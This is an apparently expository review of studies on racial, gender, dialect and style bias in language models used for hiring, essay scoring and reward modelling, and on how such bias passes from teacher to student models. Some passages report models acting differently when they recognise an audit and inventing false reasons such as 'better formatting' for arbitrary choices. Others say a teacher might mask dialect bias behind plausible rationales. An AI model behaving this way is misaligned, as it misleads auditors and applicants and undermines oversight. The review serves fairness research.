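The direction of a model's bias can depend on the task. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study in which the same models favored some groups when choosing whom to hire and penalized them when setting salaries. The wording of the job advertisement can also change the direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favored non-White candidates when the posting used inclusive language, and that some penalized them when it used phrases about cultural fit. A company's teacher model could then have different gaps for different employers' postings, and all of these gaps would enter the student's training data.

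A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and many researchers suspect that this stage, called post-training, overcorrects for bias against women and minorities. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested this by having base and instruction-tuned models each make 70,800 choices between two candidates. The regression coefficient for being female rose from 0.025 in base models to 0.136 in tuned ones, and the coefficient for being Black rose from 0.019 to 0.094. The increases were similar when the researchers compared only base and tuned versions of the same models.

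*Monocultural Biases* (2026) also found that post-training shifted hiring judgments toward Black and female candidates, but by much less (0.015 and 0.011 on its own scale). Post-training shifted judgments against candidates over 40 by 0.036. So it seems to move race and gender gaps in the direction Gao and colleagues observed, but it doesn't favor every group that discrimination law protects.

A student built from an instruction-tuned model may favor women before it sees any of the teacher's outputs. Comparing it with a control student built from a base model would make that preference look inherited from the teacher.

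### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could identify the better of two candidates and whether it preferred one of two equal candidates, which is a mistake whichever group it favors. They began with a résumé that met all of a job's requirements, then added or removed one to three qualifications to make a stronger or weaker version. To make equal pairs, they reworded the résumé and gave each copy a different name, or an award or membership that stated race and gender. The model could pick either candidate or neither.

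Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate 96 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did so only about half the time when the candidates differed by one qualification, mostly because it often chose neither candidate. For most models, over 80 percent of errors were failures to choose.

When two candidates for a software engineering job were equally qualified, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined to choose between them 99 percent of the time and GPT-5 98 percent. Gemma 3 12B declined only 37 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 18 percent. In some of their short justifications, the models acknowledged that the candidates were equally qualified and then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A student model trained on these justifications would learn to make up differences between candidates to justify an arbitrary choice.

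When names were the only cue, the models wrongly preferred White men in 10 percent of equal pairs and the other groups in 11 or 12 percent. When an award or membership stated race and gender, they wrongly preferred White men in 14 percent and the other groups in 24 percent on average. The wording may explain some of this gap, because the researchers filled one template with each group's name, and an award from an association of White men has political overtones that the other awards lack. When the models had to choose one candidate, they again chose White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

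One of the models was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the teacher for Malt's freelancer ranking. For nurse practitioner jobs, it chose the Black candidate in 37 percent of equal pairs and the White candidate in 14 percent, and declined to choose in the rest. Malt's study found that names had almost no effect when the same model scored developers one at a time. The two studies used different jobs and cues, but the contrast is another reason to audit a teacher with the prompt that produces the training labels.

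### How the test can create or hide a gap

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question decides the result. They gave five current models applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, and none of the 36 comparisons they had specified in advance was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point rating scale. This is the same direction Gao and colleagues found, but the effect is very small. When the models ranked four job applicants, the data rule out a penalty against Black names larger than 0.052 places, which is less than the 0.11 places an applicant gained by being listed first.

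The audit would have missed some effects. When the researchers planted artificial gaps in the medical rankings, they reliably detected only gaps of at least a quarter of a place. They also used only twelve profiles for each kind of decision, whereas Gao and colleagues used thousands of postings. Few of the twelve were probably near the boundary between "yes" and "no", where a name could change the answer.

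Models can also recognize an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request had been for. The models described 89 percent of the requests as tests of fairness when the four applications were otherwise identical, but only 2 percent when the applications also differed in quality. A teacher might therefore be more careful in an obvious audit than when it labels real applicants. The audit doesn't prove this, because the models also declared a tie in every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood.

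A résumé can reveal an applicant's background even without a name. A Singapore study had found that most of the remaining clues in anonymized résumés came from the languages applicants listed. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) therefore gave all 620 résumés the same language line and no personal identifiers. They varied only a short section on community work, activities and interests to suggest one of five backgrounds: Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Nine open models identified the intended background 75.7 percent of the time. They were always right when the cues were obvious, and their accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69 percent when the cues were faint.

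This had little effect on scores. The researchers estimated that any effect shared across the models was below 0.13 points out of 100. In yes-or-no shortlisting, most models accepted every candidate, so that test could not have revealed a gap.

A different test of the same résumés showed a disparity only when the models had to pick one of two candidates. In those forced choices, minority candidates appeared to be selected at only 39 percent of the Anglo rate. American regulators treat a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign. The choices depended heavily on which résumé came first and on whether it included the extra section. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94 percent of the pairs equal.

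These objections weaken earlier findings from forced choices, especially if the auditors didn't vary the order. They apply less to Gao and colleagues' results, because each prompt contained one applicant and the model could approve or reject both members of a pair. Castleman and colleagues randomized the order and let models decline, so their finding that some models choose between equally qualified applicants also stands. The remaining gaps are mostly small, often favor women and Black applicants, and vary by model and prompt. A real system may still force choices. If a recruiter has time to read only ten résumés, the system has to select ten applicants, and a preference that appears only under a forced choice then affects whose résumés get read.

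### Gaps that come through qualifications

Correspondence audits hold qualifications equal, but real applicants differ in education and experience, partly because of unequal opportunities. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that these differences remained. They then split the gap in a model's scores between men and women, or between races, into parts:

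$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1, W_{x_0}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\text{BIE} + \text{RIE}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Here $Y$ is the score, $x_0$ is female and $x_1$ is male, and $W$ stands for the résumé details that gender can influence. The direct part is how much the score would change if an applicant's gender changed but these details stayed as they would be for a woman. BIE is the part that comes through education and experience, which American law may allow if an employer can show business necessity. RIE is the part that comes through names and addresses, which act as proxies for the group.

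Yu and colleagues tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In six, the direct and indirect parts of the gap were both significant but canceled out, leaving a total gap close to zero. In another six, the gap came only through qualifications, and in six more, only through names and addresses.

A direct effect also appeared in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé had no photograph and didn't state gender or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred gender and race from the rest of the résumé. "Direct" is a little misleading here, since a model can react only to what is in the text. The researchers grouped some detailed categories for the calculation, so part of what they call direct may be the effect of particular names.

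Separating the effect of names from the effect of qualifications matters for distillation because a student trained on real applicants learns both at once. A company that compares the student's average scores for men and women could find no gap even if the student scores women lower for their names and higher for their qualifications. Testing matched pairs of applications that differ only in the name would reveal the effect of the names.

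### What a student would copy

A small gap in the teacher, such as GPT-4o-mini's 0.61 points in favor of Black names, would appear in hard labels as about six extra approvals per thousand applicants, and might affect soft labels in many more cases. Either way, it would be difficult to detect in the student. GPT-4o-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in about 4 percent of pairs. If a student did the same, an audit with 1,000 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, as large as the gap.

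Distillation could make a student look fairer if the teacher's gap is the reverse of the control student's. Suppose a control student trained on past hiring decisions favors White names by 2 points and the teacher favors Black names by 1. A distilled student with no gap treats the names more equally than the control does, but its 2-point shift toward the teacher is still inheritance. With more training on the teacher's labels, the student might come to favor Black names too.

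GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in nearly 12 percent of the race pairs, almost equally often in each direction. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found something similar in nearly a million résumé summaries in *Bias in the Tails*. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied, mainly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made the results unstable in both directions, which an ordinary fairness audit might miss. A student trained on many such judgments may average out the variation if it follows no pattern. But if the teacher consistently rates particular names lower, the student could learn to do the same, even when the average difference between groups is zero.

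A student that scores one applicant at a time can't learn the teacher's preference for the first résumé in a list, so that preference mostly adds random error to the student's training labels. But if the list was already sorted, for instance by a site's old ranking, the applicants the site used to favor would get higher labels, and the student would learn to favor people like them.

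## Audits of dialect, hedging and writing style

Most recent language models treat job applicants with distinctively Black names about as well as applicants with White names, or slightly better. They judge African American English (also called African American Vernacular English or African American Language) much more harshly. Before a teacher model scores a résumé, engineers can remove the applicant's name more easily than the applicant's way of writing.

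Sociolinguists can test reactions to dialect with the matched-guise method, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects, often by the same person, and rate each speaker's character. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, describe a 1999 field version by Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, in which one person phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly White neighborhoods, the caller got fewer appointments when speaking African American or Chicano English.

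### Dialect prejudice in older models

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, along with translations into standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. The association between an adjective $x$ and the dialect is then

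$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid v(t^i_a))}{P(x \mid v(t^i_s))}$$

Here $t^i_a$ and $t^i_s$ are the two versions of tweet $i$, and $v$ is the prompt around them. If "lazy" is typically twice as probable after the dialect version, $q$ is about 0.69. A model can have this association without ever writing the word "lazy", so $q$ measures what a teacher associates with a dialect but not whether its written verdicts would pass the association on to a student.

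The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which White Americans had also chosen to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The jobs most weakly linked to the dialect mostly require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, while the most strongly linked jobs included cook, soldier and guard.

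In mock trials where the only evidence was a single tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction 68.7 percent of the time for African American English and 62.1 percent for standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. These figures combine tweets matched in meaning across the dialects with unmatched tweets, so differences in topic may contribute to the gaps, although Hofmann and colleagues found consistent results for both kinds. The size of the gaps is weak evidence of what a model would do with a full case file.

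When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". Training on human feedback seems to have improved only these direct answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, their favorability rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which didn't have that training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. The favorability of the adjectives linked to the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

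### Names and dialect in nineteen newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) compared names and dialect in the same 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The names experiment produced 4,009,521 judgments and the dialect experiment produced 144,402.

The names experiment combined 200 first names associated with White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arab people with 211 short self-introductions written for the experiment, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine". The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, including whether the person was hireable, intelligent or lazy. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for a minority name minus the share for a White name of the same gender.

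The dialect experiment used 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages, rewritten in African American English with nine documented features such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". The models answered 14 questions about the introductions and rated the messages for anger and toxicity.

| Question | Black names minus White names | African American English minus standard English |
|---|---|---|
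| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |

All 19 models favored Black names on hireability, though the difference was not significant for any single model. All 19 also favored Arab names, by an average of 0.076, and the difference was significant for 12 of them. However, every model rated speakers of African American English less hireable, and the difference was significant for 14 models. The average gap for dialect was about ten times as large as the one for Black names.

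Llama 4 Maverick was an extreme case. It rated the tone as professional in 94 percent of judgments of the standard introductions and in none of the dialect versions. It also answered that the person had probably been to prison in 22 percent of judgments of the dialect versions and in none of the standard ones, although Törnberg had kept anything related to crime out of the texts.

Fifteen pairs of introductions is a very small sample. Each model judged them over many rounds, which shows how stable its answers are for these texts but not how it would treat others. The 19 models also aren't independent confirmations, since they all read the same pairs. A gap of 0.774 is far too large to be due to chance in sampling, but other texts could produce a much smaller one. Törnberg used each dialect feature wherever the grammar allowed, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that stereotypes grow stronger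 when dialect features are denser. The introductions also contained almost no information about qualifications, so the models had little to judge by besides name or dialect, and either might matter less in a full résumé.

### The explanation from visible bias

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to see, such as a model scoring the same text lower under the name Lakisha than under Emily. A penalty for dialect is harder to spot. Training would then have overcorrected for name-based discrimination in hiring and left the other stereotypes in place.

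Some evidence supports Törnberg's account. Hireability was the only question on which the models consistently favored minority names, and they still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 also supports it, as does the finding that instruction-tuned models favor Black candidates more than base models do. But Törnberg tested only finished models, so he couldn't observe what training had changed. His account also doesn't easily explain the differences between groups. Audits and public debate in the United States have concentrated on Black names, yet Arab names got more than twice the advantage that Black names did, and Hispanic names got none (−0.001).

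*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against Törnberg's explanation. Three models rated the tweets from Hofmann and colleagues' matched pairs on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias grew when the prompt stated which dialect a tweet was in. If training had made models careful whenever race is visible, the label should have reduced the bias. The test differs somewhat from asking about African Americans directly, because the models were rating tweets and the label may have drawn attention to the wording. A narrower version of Törnberg's explanation could still be right, in which developers corrected a few familiar tests, such as hiring by name, without teaching the models any general rule about race.

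Prestige is another possible explanation. Abdullah and Orji compared standard American English with African American English and two Nigerian varieties: Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, and Nigerian Pidgin, which many people look down on as "broken English". They measured how strongly ten open models linked 260 matched sentences in each variety to adjectives about tenants, neighbors and roommates. All ten linked African American English and Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English, with Pidgin faring worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English for tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal.

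The models judged the two Nigerian varieties differently, which suggests they were responding to more than nationality or race. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, so they may partly reflect how a model imitates Nigerian writing, though two native speakers checked them. Still, correcting for race alone would probably not remove a penalty for low-prestige wording.

Dialect gaps can also depend on how texts are presented to the teacher. Kondapally and colleagues found much larger gaps when a model rated both versions of a tweet side by side than when it rated them separately, although several Llama models didn't show this consistently. Törnberg presented dialect texts in mixed batches of ten, which may have enlarged the gaps he found. The same could happen when a teacher's training labels come from prompts that list many candidates, as they do for Malt's freelancers.

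### Hedged answers in job interviews

Hedges are phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "sort of". In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions, many of them about software engineering. Seven open models rated the answers from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth, where 3 means "meets requirements". Each model scored 20 hedged and 20 confident interviews of ten questions each.

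| Model | Hedged | Confident | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.44 | 3.74 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.65 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2.80 | 3.44 | 0.64 |
| Command R+ | 2.65 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 2.86 | 3.39† | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 2.83 | 3.24 | 0.41 |

† The paper prints 3.89 here, but its overall average and its later figure for Phi-4's gap both imply 3.39.

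On average, hedged answers scored 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. The hedged average was therefore about 20 percent lower, not the 25.6 percent reported in the paper. For six of the seven models, the confident average was above "meets requirements" and the hedged average below it.

Some of this gap may come from content. When asked how they balance several projects, the hedging candidate says they try to "prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact", while the confident one also mentions using task management tools. In another pair, the confident candidate says that Big-O notation, which expresses how an algorithm's running time or memory use grows, describes the worst case. The hedging candidate says it "mainly" describes the worst case, which is more accurate because programmers also use the notation for average cases.

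Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging as a marker of gender, but the link is weak. In a study of job interviews that they cite, women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men used 20.3. The three sample answers printed in the paper contain about 60 per thousand. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number of hedges, the difference of 1.8 would lower women's scores by about 0.02 points on average, compared with 0.67 for a fully hedged interview. The models may therefore have a strong style stereotype that harms heavy hedgers of either gender but produces almost no gap between men and women.

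The researchers also removed "a" and "the" from answers, as native speakers of Russian or Korean often do when writing English. Four of the seven models treated these answers significantly differently.

Telling the models to ignore hedging reduced the average gap from 0.67 to 0.60, and adding examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.52. Fine-tuning on pairs of answers worked better, reducing the gap from 0.55 to 0.23 among the five models that the researchers could fine-tune.

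### Essays by non-native writers

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays by American schoolchildren on a six-point scale. In separate sessions, it guessed whether each writer was a native speaker of English. It was right about 82 percent of the time, but 90 percent of the writers were native speakers, so always guessing "native" would have been more accurate. GPT-4o did better than that strategy on only one of the six essay topics.

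Among writers whose background GPT-4o guessed correctly, its scores differed from the human graders' by 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the rest, the two groups' errors were almost equal. In a regression, correct recognition reduced the error by 0.16 for native writers but increased it by 0.34 for non-native writers (an interaction term of +0.50).

The paper doesn't report whether GPT-4o scored these writers too high or too low. Some of the regression's baseline errors are negative, so the errors have a direction, but the paper doesn't specify which direction is positive. The errors also may not be caused by GPT-4o recognizing that a writer is non-native. An essay that is obviously by a non-native writer may be harder to score, whether or not the model infers who wrote it. Two-thirds of the 561 non-native writers wrote on a single topic, distance learning,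 and on another topic the interaction was negative. The study is a good reason to check essay scorers for this bias, but it doesn't show that a student model would learn to give non-native writers lower scores.

### Reward models

Reward models score a language model's answers during post-training, and the model learns to give answers that score well. Reward models don't usually judge people, but if they give lower scores to text in a particular dialect, they could pass that bias to the teacher.

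*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average after software had translated the prompts and answers into African American English. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model preferred a refusal, but it preferred an answer that gave the PIN when the word "is" was missing.

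All 17 also scored the standard version of an answer above the dialect version. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets, nine models significantly preferred the dialect, six preferred standard English, and two showed no significant preference. In the first comparison, the models may have been reacting partly to the software's awkward translations. The tweets, however, came without prompts and look nothing like the answers that reward models usually score.

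In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) changed only the dialect of the question and kept the correct answer the same. Averaged over ten reward models, scores for algorithm questions were 0.43 higher when the question was in standard English. Scores for logic and planning were higher when the question was in African American English, by 0.08 and 0.14. The difference for math was not significant, and all the effects were small relative to the variation in scores. Single dialect words such as "lil" scored higher than words found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate", but these words differ in meaning.

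Mire and colleagues show that reward models often score an assistant's answers higher when they are in standard English, even if the user writes in dialect. Yang instead tests the effect of the user's dialect and finds no consistent penalty. Neither result establishes that reward models cause the harsh judgments of people that Törnberg found, and a simple explanation is unlikely because the effects in *The Dialect Tax* change sign.

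Yang also measured how each training text would change the weights of nine base models. The standard English and dialect versions of the same problem produced less similar changes than two unrelated problems in standard English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major datasets, partly because automated quality filters remove it. A student that sees few dialect texts during distillation may therefore judge them mostly by associations from its own pretraining.

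### When style is a fair criterion

Style is a fair criterion when it is part of what the person has to demonstrate. Suppose a writing test gives up to 4 points for argument and 2 for standard written English, and the pupils know this. Two pupils argue that schools should allow phones because parents may need to reach a child in an emergency. They give the same reasons in the same order, but one leaves out most articles ("Parent may need to reach child in emergency").

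A teacher model gives the first essay 4 for argument and 2 for language, a total of 6. If it gives the other essay 4 and 1, a total of 5, the lost point is fair, provided that a native speaker with as many errors would lose it too. If it gives 3 and 1, a total of 4, it has also marked down the same argument, and that point reflects a style stereotype. A student model trained only on the totals learns a two-point penalty, because the totals don't separate the fair point from the unfair one. Separate trait scores, like those that the essay scorer RaDME learns from, would let an auditor compare the argument scores alone.

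Suppose two electricians apply for a job wiring houses. One writes, "I have been wiring houses for nine years and have never failed an inspection." The other writes, "I been wiring houses nine years and ain't never failed no inspection." If a model scores them 80 and 65, the 15-point difference has nothing to do with wiring. The penalty would fall mostly on Black applicants, even if the model never saw a name.

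If the job included writing reports for customers, the employer could reasonably ask for standard written English. But a casual introduction is poor evidence of that skill, because many people who speak African American English switch to standard English in formal writing. A sample report would be better. The business-necessity test in American law similarly concerns whether a hiring criterion is relevant to the job.

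The criteria in a teacher's prompt can hide this problem. A prompt that asks for every applicant's "professional tone" will put a dialect penalty into the training labels, even for jobs where tone hardly matters. A model that calls "ain't" unprofessional may be describing the conventions of American offices correctly, but Törnberg objects that nothing in the dialect itself justifies the penalty. Both can be true, so whether the penalty is fair depends on whether the job requires those conventions. They could not justify rating the dialect's speakers as less intelligent, as 16 of his 19 models did.

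Penalizing hedging is reasonable in some cases and not in others. An employer hiring a salesperson may have good reason to want confident answers. But a model that marks down a candidate for saying "mainly" about Big-O notation rewards the less accurate, unhedged answer.

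## What written reasons add to biased judgments

Most of the audits above measured a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer. Many student models also learn from the teacher's written reasons, which could change how much of a stereotype they pick up.

The teacher's reasons could carry more of the stereotype than its verdicts. A teacher might give two bookkeepers from different groups the same score of 74 and still call one "meticulous" and the other "adequate", or writing the reasons first might lead it to score them differently. A student trained on reasons and verdicts would then show a larger gap between groups than one trained on verdicts alone.

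Written reasons could also expose a stereotype. If a teacher model writes that an applicant who volunteers at a mosque may not fit in with the team, a reviewer can find that rationale and discard it. A student model trained on the remaining rationales should show a smaller gap between its judgments of different groups.

Written reasons could also hide the teacher model's bias. A teacher might lower an applicant's score because of their dialect but write "limited leadership experience". Discarding the openly biased rationales would then barely change the score gap between dialects, and the student model would learn to justify that gap with reasons that sound legitimate.

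More than one of these can be true of the same teacher. Writing reasons could also reduce bias if it makes the teacher rely more on the evidence. Most available studies test the teacher's outputs before any student learns from them.

### Anonymous résumés in Singapore

The most direct test is *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), which compared hiring judgments with and without a short explanation. The researchers collected 100 real Singaporean job postings and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each. Every résumé had small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that its score had room to rise.

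The researchers then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club and building custom PCs, and one for a Malay woman listed Malay, an art club and henna art. Five versions for each of the eight groups made 40 variants per job and 4,000 in all, plus the 100 neutral originals. None of the variants included a name, but language models and 32 professionals in Singapore recognized the intended ethnicity almost every time.

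Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged the résumés in two ways. In the comparison task, a model compared a variant with its neutral original and chose one or declared a tie. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each comparison ran in both orders. In the scoring task, a model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group reached the top score for a job. Each model did both tasks once giving only a verdict and once writing two or three sentences of explanation first.

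The measure of disparity is the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups:

$$D = \max_g r_g - \min_g r_g$$

Here $r_g$ is group $g$'s win rate or its rate of top scores.

| Average over 18 models | Verdict only (95% interval) | Explanation first (95% interval) | Models whose gap shrank | Models whose gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.065 (0.043–0.088) | 0.072 (0.052–0.094) | 9 | 9 |
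| Scoring | 0.063 (0.048–0.079) | 0.072 (0.057–0.089) | 8 | 10 |

In direct comparisons, the average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points with explanations. Tan and colleagues write that asking for explanations "may amplify bias", but explanations had no consistent effect in either direction. The intervals overlap heavily, and about as many models improved as got worse.

Even the small average increase may not reflect a stronger stereotype. The gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked of the eight groups can't be negative, so any random variation that explanations add to the verdicts will tend to widen it. The models also agreed less on how to rank the groups when they wrote explanations. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement fell from 0.73 to 0.64 in the comparisons and from 0.48 to 0.42 in the scoring. If explanations had strengthened a stereotype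 that the models shared, agreement should have risen.

The order was similar with and without explanations. Chinese men most often came first, and Malay and Indian applicants tended to come last. Some of this may reflect a guess that Mandarin would help in some of these jobs, though no posting required it. Four models also compared résumés that differed from the original only in the language line, and all four favored the Mandarin version most. The gap between languages was under 1 percentage point for Mistral Small and 13 points for GPT-5 mini.

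Adding a "reasons" field to a teacher's prompt could therefore widen or narrow the teacher's gap, and an engineer would have to run the prompt with and without the field to find out which. The study measured verdicts, not the content of the explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations revealed the stereotype or hid it.

### Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also released several smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's output, mostly on subjects such as mathematics and programming. Two research teams have compared these smaller models with ordinary instruction-tuned models on BBQ, a set of questions that tests reliance on stereotypes.

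In one BBQ question, a grandfather and his granddaughter are outside a Walmart trying to book an Uber, and the model has to choose who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't reveal this, so the correct answer is "unknown", and "the grandfather" is the stereotyped answer. A second version adds that the granddaughter was struggling with the app, which makes her the correct answer. BBQ calls the first version ambiguous and the second disambiguated.

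In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025) had both kinds of model reason step by step. The "lean" in the table is the absolute difference between the shares of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers.

| Model | Ambiguous: correct | Ambiguous: lean | Disambiguated: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 92.9% | 3.4 | 83.6% |
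| Qwen 7B, trained on R1 | 84.3% | 6.6 | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 80.0% | 7.1 | 87.7% |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1 | 78.9% | 7.9 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 98.7% | 1.0 | 89.7% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1 | 91.7% | 5.2 | 95.4% |

R1's students did better when the text contained the answer and worse when it didn't. They were readier to name somebody.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, had earlier found the opposite on ambiguous questions. The Llama student answered 90 percent correctly, against 82 percent for the instruction-tuned Llama, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student answered 95 percent correctly, against 93 percent for its counterpart. Part of the disagreement arises because Wu and colleagues included two extra question sets, which combine race with gender or class, and the students did very well on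 them. On the nine categories that both teams used, the Llama student scored about 85 percent against 74, and both Qwen models scored about 92.

The prompts probably explain much of the rest. Wu and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to output only an answer, while Luo and colleagues had them reason first. On the shared categories, both models scored 6 or 7 points lower in Wu and colleagues' tests. If the prompts are the cause, the two results are compatible. Reasoning helps an instruction-tuned model with these questions, and R1's students reason about them less well than instruction-tuned models do. Wu and colleagues also report a bias score, but it adds little because their formula makes a higher score better while their discussion treats it as worse.

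Neither comparison isolates what the students learned from R1. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of model also differ in training data and objectives. Meta and Alibaba gave their instruction-tuned models extensive post-training, which can teach a model to answer "unknown" to a loaded question, while DeepSeek started from models without that training. DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from a version specialized for mathematics. Neither team had a control student or tested the full R1, so the results can't show whether the teacher had the same bias.

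Luo and colleagues also tested R1's students without reasoning. They filled in the reasoning with a single remark that the thinking was finished, so the model had to answer at once. The Qwen 7B student's accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 84.3 to 26.1 percent, and its lean rose from 6.6 to 13.1. The Llama student's accuracy fell from 78.9 to 63.6 percent.

If the Qwen student's errors leaned toward the stereotype throughout, about 11 percent of its answers were stereotyped with reasoning and 44 percent without. Reasoning prevented many errors, but a larger share of the remaining ones were stereotyped (about 71 percent, against 59 percent without reasoning).

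This is strong evidence that these students depend on their reasoning. It is weaker evidence that training on reasons makes a student fairer, because DeepSeek trained the models to reason first, and nobody would expect them to do well without that step. A student trained only on answers might do much better without reasoning.

### Reasons that reduced stereotyped answers

In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) trained three ordinary models on a teacher model's written reasoning. The teacher, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, wrote reasoning for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The researchers trained the three models only on reasoning that led to the correct answer, a method they call ReGiFT. They then tested the models on BBQ's questions about age, religion and nationality, and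 compared them with the same three models trained on SQuAD's correct answers alone.

| Llama 3.1 8B, percent correct | Age, ambiguous | Age, disambiguated | Religion, ambiguous | Religion, disambiguated | Nationality, ambiguous | Nationality, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 15.8 | 77.8 | 12.5 | 66.5 | 15.3 | 68.8 |
| Answers only | 71.3 | 63.8 | 69.0 | 62.6 | 72.5 | 67.6 |
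| Reasoning and answers | 75.8 | 93.3 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 96.6 |

The answers-only model is close to the control student this topic needs. Training on reasoning raised accuracy on ambiguous age questions by 60 points, but training on answers alone raised it by 55. Training and test used the same instruction to write "Not in background" when the passage lacks the answer, so any training on SQuAD would teach the models to do this more often. The low starting figures may also reflect the format, since an instruction-tuned Llama of the same size got 80 percent of ambiguous questions right when Luo and colleagues listed "unknown" among the options.

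Reasoning helped most clearly on the disambiguated questions, where it raised accuracy by about 28 points or more over training on answers alone. The answers-only Llama abstained too readily, while the one trained on reasoning was better at answering when the text settled the question. This benefit probably extends to some judgments about people, such as whether a résumé shows that someone holds a license. However, Kabra and colleagues measure only accuracy and don't report how many of the remaining errors were stereotyped.

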